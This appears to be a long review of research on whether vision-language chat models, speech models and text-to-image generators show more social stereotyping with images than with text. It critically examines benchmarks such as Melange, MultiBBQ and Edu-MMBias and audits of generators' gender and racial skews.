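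The score is easy to miscalculate because BBQ's labels mark the group that a stereotype is about, while the stereotyped answer depends on the question. It is the woman for "secretary" and the man for "board chair". If a researcher counts "the woman" as the stereotyped answer both times, a model that always follows the stereotype will score 50%, the same as choosing at random. The average in Melange was 49.6% without a correction for this and 77% with it.

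When the models committed to an answer, the corrected share of stereotyped answers was lower with pictures (72.5%) than with text (85.3%). But they committed far more often with pictures. Averaged over the 23 models, they gave a committed answer about 50% of the time with pictures and 21% with text, and abstained otherwise. Multiplying these rates by the stereotyped shares gives a rough breakdown of all answers.

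| Answer | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 79% | 50% |
| Follows the stereotype | 18% | 36% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 3% | 14% |

This is a rough calculation from averages. It gives every model the same weight, and the stereotyped proportions leave out socioeconomic status and most of the race scenarios because the researchers had no stereotype labels for them. Still, it shows that the answer depends on how "more biased" is defined. With pictures, a user would get about twice as many stereotyped answers. The excess of stereotyped answers over contrary ones grew less, from about 15 points to 22, and the share of committed answers that were stereotyped fell. Of the roughly 29 extra committed answers in every hundred, about 18 followed the stereotype and 11 went against it, which looks like a mixture of stereotyping and guessing.

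### Are the two versions really the same question?

The text and picture versions differ in their answer options as well as in modality. In the text setting, the options name the groups, so a model chooses between "the man", "the woman" and "unknown". In the picture settings, it chooses between left, right and "unknown". Developers often train models to be careful with questions about social groups, and the words "man" and "woman" next to each other may be enough to trigger that caution. Rezaei and colleagues chose the neutral labels because named options would have identified the groups in words as well as in the picture. That was sensible, but the gap between the settings therefore combines the effect of the picture with the effect of the wording. Researchers could separate the two by also running the pictures with named options, or the text with "the first person" and "the second person".

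Newer models may also have seen the written questions, or discussions of them, during training, because BBQ has been public since 2022. The pictures were new, so this exposure would raise abstention only on the text version. In *Fairness Failure Modes of Multimodal LLMs*, Chen, Cai and colleagues give this risk as one reason for rewording the BBQ text in their own version with pictures.

The picture-only setting also leaves out the story. A model is shown two people in an office and asked "Who was the secretary?", without being told about a late meeting. The third setting, which adds a neutral description, restored an average of only 4.7 of the 29 points, so the missing story can't be the main reason for the gap. It mattered more for some models, such as InternVL3.5-14B, which regained 16 of the 45 points it had lost.

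Rezaei and colleagues also checked whether the order of the options affected the answers. Models mildly preferred certain letters and chose "unknown" somewhat more often when it was option C. But BBQ puts "unknown" in each of the three positions almost equally often. When the researchers rotated the options for one model, its abstention rate with pictures varied by only one point.

The pictures are harder to defend, because all of them are synthetic and the researchers did not control facial expressions or the colour of clothes. If Flux tended to draw older people looking puzzled, a model that picked the older person as "out of touch with modern times" would have a little evidence that the written version never provides. The models also identified the intended religion 85% of the time, presumably because Flux drew distinctive clothes or headwear. Real photographs have similar problems. *Bias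 in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports that incidental features of a picture that correlate with gender can strongly affect a model's measured bias, while lighting, which has little connection with gender, hardly matters.

### Questions with a known answer

None of Melange's questions can be answered from the evidence given, so a model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score. MultiBBQ, by Chen and colleagues, covers gender, race, religion and age, and includes questions that can be answered. In one, a picture shows a woman and a man, and the text says that the woman is good at science and wants to study physics, while the man did badly in maths and wants to change subject. When the question is who wants to leave science, the right answer is the man, which goes against the stereotype.

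| Model | "Unknown" when the picture settles nothing | Right answer when the text settles it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.7% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.8% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.1% | 91.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 6.0% | 80.9% |

Judged only by abstention, GPT-4o was the fairest of the 28 models that Chen and colleagues tested, but this was partly due to a general tendency not to pick anyone. It answered "unknown" even to two thirds of the negative questions that had a known answer. LLaVA-1.6-13B could use evidence when there was some but almost never abstained when there was none. We can't tell from Melange how much of a model's abstention with text is sound judgement and how much is a general tendency not to pick anyone.

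Chen and colleagues also report that multimodal models were more biased than the language models they were built on. But their results for pictures with and without text don't match those from Melange. Adding a description raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's abstention rate from 50% to 67% in MultiBBQ, but lowered it slightly, from 66% to 64%, in Melange. The pictures in MultiBBQ also differed between the two settings, so the description may not have caused the increase.

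### Other sets of pictures

Another approach is to keep the picture the same and change only the person in it. Fraser and Kiritchenko built PAIRS, a set of such parallel images, in 2024 and asked models questions like whether the person was a chief executive or a secretary. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2025) applied the idea on a larger scale in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*. Parallel images are a good way to test whether a person's appearance biases a model, because if the answer changes when a woman replaces a man at the same desk, the setting can't be the reason. To test whether pictures produce more bias than words, researchers would also need a written version of each scene.

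*SB-Bench* (Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues, 2025) instead addresses the problem of synthetic images by pairing BBQ-style questions with real photographs. A practical difficulty is that models often decline to answer its questions or express uncertainty. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how often five recent models did so on 300 questions from each of several image benchmarks. The rate was 80% to 100% on *SB-Bench* and 35% to 81% on PAIRS.

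"Unsure" is the fair answer when the question is which of two strangers is more intelligent, so Hirota and colleagues' counts of these answers are another estimate of how often models abstain with pictures. Hirota and colleagues treat the answers as a failure of the benchmarks, because they leave too little data to calculate a bias score. Two models appear in all three sets, and their results show how much the choice of pictures and wording matters.

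| Questions | InternVL3.5-38B abstains | Qwen2.5-VL-32B abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Written BBQ questions, Rezaei and colleagues | 91% | 94% |
| Synthetic pictures, Rezaei and colleagues | 38% | 81% |
| Synthetic pictures, Chen and colleagues | 65% | 76% |
| Photographs from *SB-Bench*, Hirota and colleagues | 80% | 90% |

The gap between text and pictures for InternVL3.5-38B ranges from 11 to 53 points across the sets, though its direction is always the same. The sets cover different categories, and the last row rests on 300 questions and a slightly different definition of abstention. According to Rezaei and colleagues, *SB-Bench* refers to the characters by written names. If so, the higher abstention there would fit the suspicion that words for social groups make models more careful.

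### GPT-4o and the students

*Edu-MMBias* compared models' bias towards students shown in pictures and students described in text. It used DALL-E 3 to draw students who differed in race, gender, social class, hobbies or health. In a "cognitive" test, models paired a student with positive or negative labels and stated their confidence. In a "behavioural" test, they chose between two equally qualified students, for instance for a recommendation. On both tests, an index of 0.5 means no preference, and "severity" is the distance from 0.5. Only GPT-4o was also tested with written descriptions.

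| Attribute | Cognitive: text | Cognitive: pictures | Behavioural: text | Behavioural: pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.012 | 0.215 | 0.009 | 0.187 |
| Social class | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.063 | 0.154 |
| Health | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.128 |
| Gender | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.060 |
| Hobbies | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

The differences for race are large. If GPT-4o never declined to choose, a behavioural severity of 0.009 would correspond to a 51–49 split between the two students, and 0.187 to a 69–31 split. With pictures, the bias was statistically significant for race, class and health but not for gender or hobbies, and with text it was not significant for any of the five.

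The paper concludes that pictures bring back stereotypes that safety training had suppressed. The severity scores don't establish this, because they don't show which group a model favours. Most of the ten models favoured students from poorer backgrounds, which the paper calls a compensatory bias. If GPT-4o did the same, its higher severity for class reflects a stronger preference for poorer students, not a return of prejudice against them. The preference for healthy students is closer to an ordinary stereotype.

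The behavioural index also scores a refusal as 0.5, the same as an even-handed choice. A model that refused every written question and answered every pictured one would therefore appear fair with text and biased with pictures, even if its underlying preference were the same in both. As with Melange, the result may reflect differences in refusals as much as differences in preference.

### Qwen2.5 with and without vision

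Story writing avoids the problem of refusals. In their main experiment, Hirota and colleagues gave a model a photograph of a face, described it as the user's own, and asked for a short story about an imaginary person. The user's gender should not affect that character's job, degree or personality. GPT-4o included mechanics more often in stories for men and nurses more often in stories for women.

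For each job or other trait, they calculated how unevenly it was split between stories for male and female users. With two groups, the score is the difference between the two shares, on a scale from 0 to 100. If 60% of the engineers appear in stories for men and 40% in stories for women, the score is 20. The model's overall score is the average over all traits.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 27.32 when given photographs. Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model of the same generation and size, scored 21.43 when the prompt opened with a phrase such as "Hi! I'm a woman." These scores correspond to average splits of about 64–36 and 61–39. Hirota and colleagues suggest that either the photographs or the multimodal training could have caused the difference. Their test cannot show which, because it changed both the model and the input. Giving Qwen2.5-VL-7B the written phrase instead of photographs would have separated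 the two explanations. A score near 21 would point to the photographs as the cause, and a score near 27 would point to the training.

The scoring method also makes the result less certain. A job that appears in only one story scores 100, because it is linked to only one gender. If photographs led to more varied stories, more jobs would appear only once or twice, and the average could rise without any extra stereotyping. The six-point difference is also between two single scores with no margin of error, so it is at best weak evidence that photographs increase bias.

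### A test in which pictures reduced bias

Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements of Politeness and Offensiveness*, found the opposite while keeping the model the same. They asked four open chat models to predict how someone would rate the politeness or offensiveness of a comment. The prompt either named the person's group, as in "a White man", or referred to the person in an attached photograph. They used 300 photographs, 100 each of people who had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, and 1,500 comments for each task.

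Differences between races and between men and women were usually larger when the group was named in words than when it was shown in a photograph, though photographs did not eliminate them. When the group was named, Gemma3-12B was much more likely to predict a rating of "not polite at all" for a Black person, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B tended to give Asian people the more favourable ratings. Gemma3-12B also reversed one gap, predicting "barely polite" more often for men when the group was named and more often for women when it was shown.

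Poor recognition of race could explain some of this, because a model cannot apply a racial stereotype to a face whose race it has misread. LLaVA-13B correctly identified only 79% of the Black faces, and Llama3.2-Vision-11B 76%. But Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which identified 99% and 98%, also showed smaller differences with photographs. The size of the reduction is less clear, because Kamruzzaman and Kim present most of the results as charts, and the test statistics in the main paper compare different pairs of groups for text and for pictures. The researchers also repeated each written phrase 50 times to match the number of photographs, which makes the differences for text look more certain than they are.

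The task may matter more than any of this. The written prompt is close to a request for a generalisation about a group, and "unknown" is not among the answers. In Melange, text produced less stereotyping than pictures overall because the models abstained so often. When they did pick someone, the stereotyping rate was higher with text (85%) than with pictures (73%). The two studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. Naming a group in words seems to make a model more likely to abstain if it can, and more likely to stereotype if it answers. The Qwen2.5 stories don't fit this pattern, since the model with photographs scored higher on a task without refusals, but the text and photograph conditions also used different models.

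### Speech

There is less evidence on whether models are more biased when they hear speech than when they read text. *VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used a speech synthesiser to read BBQ's situations aloud in 16 voices, and compared two speech models with the text-only models they were built on. On BBQ's scale, zero means no preference and a negative score means a preference against the stereotype. In situations with too little information to answer, the average score over 11 categories was −0.22 for Llama 3.1 and −0.06 for LLaMA-Omni, its speech version. It was −0.24 for Qwen and −0.15 for Qwen2-Audio. Both speech models were closer to neutral, although Choi and colleagues describe the change in the Qwen models as an increase in bias. It would be odd for four models to lean against stereotypes in every category, so the signs may be wrong. This comparison also changed the model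 and the input at the same time.

Their voice test is cleaner, because it kept the model and the words the same. LLaMA-Omni's answers differed significantly between male and female voices on questions about gender, race and socioeconomic status. Its bias score for socioeconomic status changed by up to 5.3 points, while Qwen2-Audio's scores in these three categories changed by half a point or less. The voice belongs to a narrator, not to either person in the story, so it should not have affected the answers.

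## Why would adding images make stereotypes stronger?

Most of the tests on chat models found more stereotyped answers with pictures than with text. Researchers have suggested that the cause is the safety training, the language model, the image encoder or the photographs, and more than one of these explanations could be true.

### Does fairness training carry over to pictures?

Developers train chat models to be careful with questions about social groups, for instance by rewarding them for declining to guess which of two strangers is a criminal. If most of the training examples contain only text, a model may learn to be careful when it processes words like "the woman" or "the Black man", but not when a photograph supplies the same information. The language model receives the photograph as a series of embeddings, which may not trigger the same caution.

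This would explain why the models in *Melange* could tell the two people in a picture apart but still abstained less often. *Edu-MMBias* relies on the same idea when it calls images a "backdoor" around safety training, but neither study tests it directly. A direct test would give one model extra fairness training on written examples only, and measure how often it abstained with text and with pictures before and after. If abstention rose from 50% to 90% with text but only to 60% with pictures, most of the training's effect would not have carried over to pictures.

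Some results suggest that fairness training partly carries over to images. GPT-4o, the model on which the "backdoor" claim is based, almost always abstained on MultiBBQ's unanswerable questions about pictures. In one *Edu-MMBias* test, a model is shown a student's picture, then a meaningless grey texture, and rates the texture as pleasant or unpleasant. Models with heavy safety training, such as GPT-5.2, consistently gave positive ratings. Their training may therefore affect how they respond to pictures, although the paper doesn't compare any model with a version that lacks this training.

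### Expectations from language

A language prior could also override what a picture shows. *When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the sentence "Some women are playing ___ on the beach". A language model predicts "volleyball", and a chat model may still give that answer when shown a photograph in which the women are playing soccer and the men volleyball. The paper's sentences describe everyday scenes, so the study is about expectations in general, not social stereotypes.

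They measured the strength of the prior by running each model without the picture and comparing the probability of its guess with that of the right word:

prior = P(guess) / [P(guess) + P(right word)]

If the model gives "volleyball" 45% and "soccer" 5%, the prior is 0.9. Across 2,839 sentences, all five models made more mistakes when the prior was stronger. The formula may explain part of this, because it gives 0.5 when the text-only guess is right and usually more when it is wrong.

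Fang and colleagues then asked four of the models yes-or-no questions to find out where they went wrong. Even when a model stuck to its wrong guess, it could usually confirm that somebody was playing soccer and that it was the women. But in these cases the models rejected false statements, such as that the women were playing volleyball, only 16% to 30% of the time, compared with 53% to 61% when they had used the picture to correct their guess. The right answer to the questions about false statements was always "no", so a habit of answering "yes" would lower both figures, but it wouldn't easily explain the difference between them.

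Fang and colleagues add that the effect is harder to find in stronger models. The leading models of 2025 still showed it, however. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five of them on counting questions about pictures altered to contradict familiar facts. On average, 75.7% of the answers gave the usual number instead of the one in the picture.

Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ViD*, apply the idea to gender. They blame language priors when a chat model labels a female guard as male. They adjusted three models so that the words drew more on the image, which raised LLaVA's gender score on COCO photographs from 0.67 to 0.998, where 1 is best. But their other figures don't fit the explanation well. Before the adjustment, the models leaned towards "female" in seven of the nine combinations of model and photograph set, and towards "male" in none.

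The language prior cannot explain by itself why adding a picture would make a stereotype stronger, because a model that answers a written question has the same prior and no picture to correct it. The prior could still explain why a picture fails to remove a stereotype, as happened when Ross and colleagues tested joint encoders with counter-stereotypical images.

### Does the bias come from the image pathway?

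Researchers have tried to locate the bias with causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause produces its effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), which applied the method to gender bias in language models, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their health. The drug's indirect effect is the part that passes through the aspirin, and the rest is its direct effect. In a neural network, researchers can separate the two by running the model twice and copying internal activity from one run into the other.

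Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, did this with GLIP, a model that takes an image and a list of object names and finds the objects. They measured bias through false alarms, such as reporting a handbag that isn't there. For each object, they took the difference between the false-alarm rates in pictures of men and of women, then added up the differences. The analysis had four steps:

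1. Run GLIP normally and record the bias.
2. Remove gender from one input, either by masking the people in the image or by replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text. The fall in bias is the total effect of that input.
3. Restore the normal input, but give one component, such as the image encoder, the activity it had in step 2. The fall in bias is now the indirect effect through that component.
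4. Remove gender from the input again, but keep the component at its normal activity. This gives the direct effect.

| | Bias on COCO | Bias on PASCAL-SENTENCE |
|---|---|---|
| Normal input | 1.434 | 0.763 |
| People masked in the image | 0.967 (−32.57%) | 0.664 (−12.98%) |
| Neutral words in the text | 1.212 (−15.48%) | 0.720 (−5.64%) |

Masking the people in the images removed more than twice as much bias as using neutral wording did. Changing only the image encoder's activity, as in step 3, removed about 53% as much bias as masking did. Weng and colleagues concluded that image features contribute the most to the bias.

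However, the design of the comparison favours that conclusion. GLIP's text input was a list like "teddy bear, handbag, fork", which contains little information about people, while a chat model may receive a whole story. Masking a person also removes their clothes, posture and whatever they are holding, which is a much bigger change than replacing one word. Another experiment in the paper partly addresses this second point. On COCO, blending in a face of the opposite gender reduced the bias by 22%, compared with 8% for blending in the opposite gender word.

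A study of chat models reached the opposite result. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, asked questions such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" and then swapped the gender only in the question. On one set of photographs, changing the last language layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for 65% of the effect, and changing an image layer for about 35%. But the language layers were bound to matter, because the photograph stayed the same. The image layers' effect is puzzling, since LLaVA's image encoder doesn't receive the question. The result also depended on whether the question named an occupation. In InstructBLIP, the language layers had the larger effect when it did, and the image layers when it didn't.

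These two studies disagree largely because of where they put the gender cue. In Weng and colleagues' study, nearly all the gender information that could be removed was in the image, while the chat-model study changed gender only in the text. Each study found that the input containing the gender cue contributed the most bias.

Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025), in *Freeze and Reveal*, instead retrained one encoder at a time on counter-stereotypical examples and kept the rest of the model fixed. They tested how accurately the models identified the gender of people at work. The table shows the percentage-point gap in accuracy between men and women for pictures of two people.

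| Model | Original | Text side retrained | Image side retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 30 | 17 | 8 |
| PaliGemma2 | 45 | 7 | 18 |

They infer that CLIP's image encoder and PaliGemma2's text side are the more biased parts. But PaliGemma2's text side has five times as many parameters as its image side, so retraining it may just change the model more. Retraining the image side also lowered PaliGemma2's average accuracy from 68% to 56%, and a gap between groups can shrink because the model has become worse for everyone. The experiment shows which part is easier to correct, but that may not be where the bias began.

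The bias may also come from the connection between text and images. *When Pointing Becomes Profiling* (2026) studied image encoders that users can direct with words, for instance to focus on a particular person. It traced the bias to the adapters that connect the words to the image encoder, not to the text encoder or to the image encoder running without directions. This study comes closer than the others to showing that the combination itself creates bias, but it concerns a specialised kind of model.

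### Ambiguous figures become men

Some pictures don't reveal a person's gender, such as those of workers in full protective gear. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied how four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-1.6 and InternVL2.5) handle such pictures. They generated 60 pictures of faceless or obscured figures for each of 15 occupations, and a human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender.

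When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA sometimes did, usually with male words. But when asked for a one-word guess, "male" or "female", the models chose "male" for most occupations.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" guesses across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 58–88% |
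| Florist | 66% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40–73% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% |

This is more a male default than a set of occupational stereotypes. It reinforces the idea that firefighters are men, but a model that identifies nearly every hairdresser as a man contradicts the stereotype.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues then looked for gender associations inside the models. A chat model divides an image into patches and represents each patch with an embedding at every layer. For each patch, the researchers found the 20 nearest words in a balanced list of male and female words. If 14 are female and 6 male, the patch scores (14 − 6)/20 = 0.4. An image's score is the average over the 5% of its patches with the strongest scores.

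The network associated pictures of firefighters with men throughout its layers. It associated pictures of florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers with women in the middle layers, but this association fell sharply in the last layers and sometimes reversed. For nurses and makeup artists, the association with women only partly faded. No occupation lost an association with men in this way, so the researchers describe the late layers as a filter that suppresses female signals.

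Changing the activity inside Qwen2-VL also showed that these middle-layer associations influence its answers. Removing the gender component from the patches at a middle layer lowered the share of "female" guesses for nurses from 65% to 30%. Adding a female component at the middle layers raised the share for three other occupations from about 22% to 100%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect.

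It is less clear that the late filter causes the male guesses. Adding the same female component in the late layers left the answers unchanged, perhaps because the model had already extracted the relevant information from the patches. If so, a loss of female signal at that stage could not cause the male guesses. Marin-Llobet and colleagues caution that the added component was relatively weak there, because activity in the late layers is much stronger.

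Two of their comparisons count against the other explanations. A version of Qwen2-VL without instruction tuning showed a milder form of the same late drop, so fairness training can't have created it. When the model received only the name of an occupation, the female association grew towards the last layers, so the words alone don't produce the drop either. The researchers conclude that the pattern originates in the image encoder, but the drop happens in the language model's layers as they process the image patches.

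The generated pictures are another weakness, because even a faceless figure may have a typically male build. Similar internal patterns appeared with real photographs, but only for construction workers and nurses, with ten pictures of each.

### A photograph carries many cues

A photograph of a woman shows her clothes, age, expression and surroundings, all of which a sentence can leave out, and a model may have learned associations with each of them. Marin-Llobet and colleagues changed the colour of a single item of clothing and measured the model's internal associations rather than its answers. In Qwen2-VL, a pink hat roughly halved the association of construction workers with men. Pink scrubs more than doubled the association of nurses with women compared with blue scrubs.

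Extra cues can work against a stereotype as well as for it. When models picked someone in Melange, they followed the stereotype less often with pictures than with text, and Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the image pathway adds noise. Some cues are also legitimate evidence, so a model that uses a uniform to identify the guard isn't stereotyping.

These cues also make it hard to match a picture with a text. Melange, for example, does not control for expressions or clothes. Hirota and colleagues also suggest that pictures may trigger hidden biases more effectively than words because they convey a person's group less explicitly.

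Researchers could test the effect of the extra cues by adding a third version of each question that replaces the picture with a full written description. If the description produced as much bias as the picture, the extra details would be the likely cause. The description still wouldn't match the picture exactly, because it can't cover everything and mentioning a detail draws attention to it.

### Do the biases add up?

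Two biased inputs need not produce a more biased result, although all of these explanations assume that images make the bias worse. In *More is Less?*, Drissi (2024) proposes comparing the bias score for text and images combined with the score for each alone. If text alone scores 0.6 and images alone score 0.4, a combined score above 0.6 is amplification, one below 0.4 is mitigation, and anything in between is neutrality. For groups defined by religion, nationality, disability and sexual orientation, Drissi reports neutrality in 67% of cases, amplification in 22% and mitigation in 11%.

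Drissi's scores were simulated, not measured in a working model, so this result is only weak evidence against the view that modalities always compound each other's biases. The text and image scores came from random sampling, and the combined score was a weighted average of the two plus some noise. A weighted average always lies between the two numbers it combines, so only the noise could produce anything other than neutrality. The paper's counts also do not match its percentages, since 13 neutral cases, 4 of amplification and 1 of mitigation would be 72%, 22% and 6%.

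A little evidence comes from a real model, GLIP. When Weng and colleagues removed gender from both the image and the text, bias fell more than when they changed either one alone, but less than the sum of the two separate reductions. Both inputs increased the bias, and their effects partly overlapped.

Drissi's scheme is still useful because it requires separate scores for text and images. If text alone scores 0.4, images alone 0.6 and the combination 0.5, a researcher who compares the combination only with text will report amplification, and one who compares it only with images will report a reduction.

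## Do text-to-image generators exaggerate the stereotypes in their training data?

A text-to-image generator always turns words into a picture, so researchers can't compare it with a text-only or image-only version. Instead, they compare its pictures with real-world statistics or with its training images. Comparisons with real-world statistics are more common because many companies keep their training data secret. But these comparisons can't show whether a generator exaggerates the stereotypes in its training data, because a generator that exactly reproduced the skew in its training images would also differ from the real world.

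### Early comparisons with the workforce

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, used an early version of Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations, with prompts such as "A photo of the face of a housekeeper". They labelled each face by using CLIP embeddings to find which group of photographed people it most resembled. The people in the photographs had reported their own race and gender. This method classified every generated nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as a woman. It classified 99% of the generated software developers as white, whereas 56% of real software developers in the United States were white.

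The model also reversed an existing gap. In the US workforce, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white. Bianchi and colleagues note that chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and argue that the model links whiteness with prestige. The exact percentages are less certain, because the method gave every face one of three race labels (White, Black or Asian) even if none fitted, and because CLIP tends to treat White as the default.

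In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) avoided labeling the pictured figures by race or gender. They generated 2,040 reference pictures from prompts that named various ethnicities and genders, and sorted them into 24 clusters of similar pictures. They then used Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 to generate pictures of people in 146 professions, and recorded which cluster each picture fell into. The table divides the professions into fifths by the percentage of their US workers who are women. For each system, it shows the share of pictures in clusters where "woman" was one of the most common gender words.

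| Professions, by share of women | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Women are under-represented almost everywhere in this table, even in the professions where they are the majority. As with the chat models that guessed the gender of obscured figures, this is more a default to men than an exaggeration of stereotypes. In the highest fifth, DALL-E 2's pictures were closer to an even gender split than the workforce.

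Black people were also under-represented in pictures of the professions where they are most common. In the fifth of professions with the most Black workers, they make up 22.1% of the workforce, but clusters linked to the word "Black" held 16.8% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 4.5% of those from DALL-E 2.

### Have newer generators improved?

Those systems date from 2022 and are now history. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, using 20 occupations, five wordings of the prompt and 8,000 images. Women's share was below their share of the US workforce by an average of 27 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5, 28 in version 2.1, 31 in SDXL and 20 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. (The paper's headline range of 20 to 46 points mixes two kinds of average. The 46 is SDXL's gap for the ten occupations classed as historically female.)

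Some of these figures are doubtful. Gupta and Brown counted 58% of the images for historically female occupations as men, including 40% of SDXL's nurses, but *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) found that 99% of SDXL's nurses were women. *ContextBias* used a chat model to label the images and checked its labels against those of three human annotators. Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a program trained mostly on real photographs, and set it to label images even when it found no face. One of them checked 50 images and agreed with 48 of the labels, but a check that small could easily miss errors concentrated in a few occupations. Gupta and Brown also ran SDXL at 512 × 512 pixels, half its normal width and height, which may have affected its ranking as the worst of the four.

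They also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 images for each of five occupations. Men made up 100% of the construction workers, 80% of the programmers, 70% of the firefighters, 65% of the cleaners and 35% of the nurses. The average is 70%, compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models. (The paper gives 68.5%, which isn't possible with 100 images.) With only 20 images per occupation, a figure of 70% could easily be 50% or 90%.

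*Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) is a broader audit of commercial systems. Each of the 13 generators received 75 prompts, a third for stereotypically male professions, a third for stereotypically female ones and a third for neither. The table gives the percentage of men.

| Professions | US workforce | World workforce | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
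| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 84.5% | 93.0% |
| Neither | 49.8% | 52.8% | 68.3% |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 19.7% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the generators amplify occupational stereotypes, but they did so only for male professions, by 8 to 12 points depending on the workforce. They slightly weakened the stereotype for female professions, and the largest shift was in professions with no strong stereotype. So the male default persisted in 2025, though it was much weaker than in DALL-E 2. The workforce figures are a little uncertain because four language models looked them up.

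The generators also differed widely, from 46.7% men for Runway's Gen-4 to 73.3% for Recraft V3. But an overall share near half is not enough to call a generator fair, because one that drew only men in male professions and only women in female ones could also score close to 50%.

Black Forest Labs' Flux models may exaggerate gender stereotypes. *BAFIS*, an audit of occupational images, found an almost equal gender balance in FLUX.1-dev's output for simple English prompts. But *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared generators with the US workforce one occupation at a time, and found that Flux models usually exaggerated the majority gender's share in both male- and female-majority occupations. Stable Diffusion models exaggerated it in male-majority occupations but more often reduced it in female-majority ones, which is consistent with a tendency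 to generate men by default.

The answer can also depend on the country. *BAFIS* (2026) found no increase in gender bias relative to German labour statistics. German prompts produced less gender bias than English ones in most job categories, but more ethnic bias.

Some audits use an even gender split as the standard instead. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found a significant departure from a 1:1 ratio in more than 110 of 120 cases. A generator that matched the workforce exactly would fail this test for most occupations. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, treat equal shares and real-world shares as separate ideals of fairness. They criticize most audits for measuring distance from an ideal without setting an acceptable limit. One earlier study they cite set a limit, and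 only 8 of 43 occupations came within five points of the US workforce.

Prompts that don't name an occupation show a generator's defaults more directly. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, asked Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 for "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases, with 400 images per phrase from each model. More than 96% of the people in each model's 1,600 images appeared white, far above the share of white people in the United States or the world. Gemini mostly drew women and GPT mostly drew men, so not every current generator has a male default.

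*Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) surveys 103 models, using "bias" in a much wider sense than stereotyping. Vice and colleagues had each model draw 100 random objects and measured whether it left out the object, added others or repeatedly added the same extras. A model counts as more biased if it adds a tree when asked for an apple, or if its anime style makes the apple unrecognisable. By this measure, among models released from August 2022 to December 2024, general-purpose ones became less biased over time, while those tuned for art or anime became more so. This is evidence that general-purpose models follow prompts more closely, but not that they stereotype people less.

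### Countries and cultures

Stereotypes about countries are harder to measure because no labour statistics record how people dress or what their houses look like. Bianchi and colleagues relied mainly on examples. When they asked Stable Diffusion for an American man with his car, the car was shiny and new, but when they asked for an Ethiopian man with his car, it was in bad condition. A prompt for an African man and his mansion still produced a simple or broken-down house, although a Google image search could find a picture that matched the request.

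The researchers also found a geographic skew in images of household objects. They generated the objects with no place named, then with "in North America", "in Asia" or "in Africa" added to the prompt. In CLIP's embeddings, 99% of the front doors and 96% of the kitchens from the plain prompts were closest to the North American versions. Most of the world's kitchens are outside North America, so the images are clearly skewed relative to the world. They may still accurately reflect the training images, which came from a largely English-language part of the web.

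More recent generators produce similar stereotypes. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) used DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to generate images of people of 206 nationalities doing five everyday activities. Traditional dress appeared in 28.4% of the 2,060 images, sometimes when it was impractical for the activity. It was especially common for people from the Middle East, North Africa and sub-Saharan Africa. There were only ten images per nationality, so the regional pattern is more reliable than the result for any one country.

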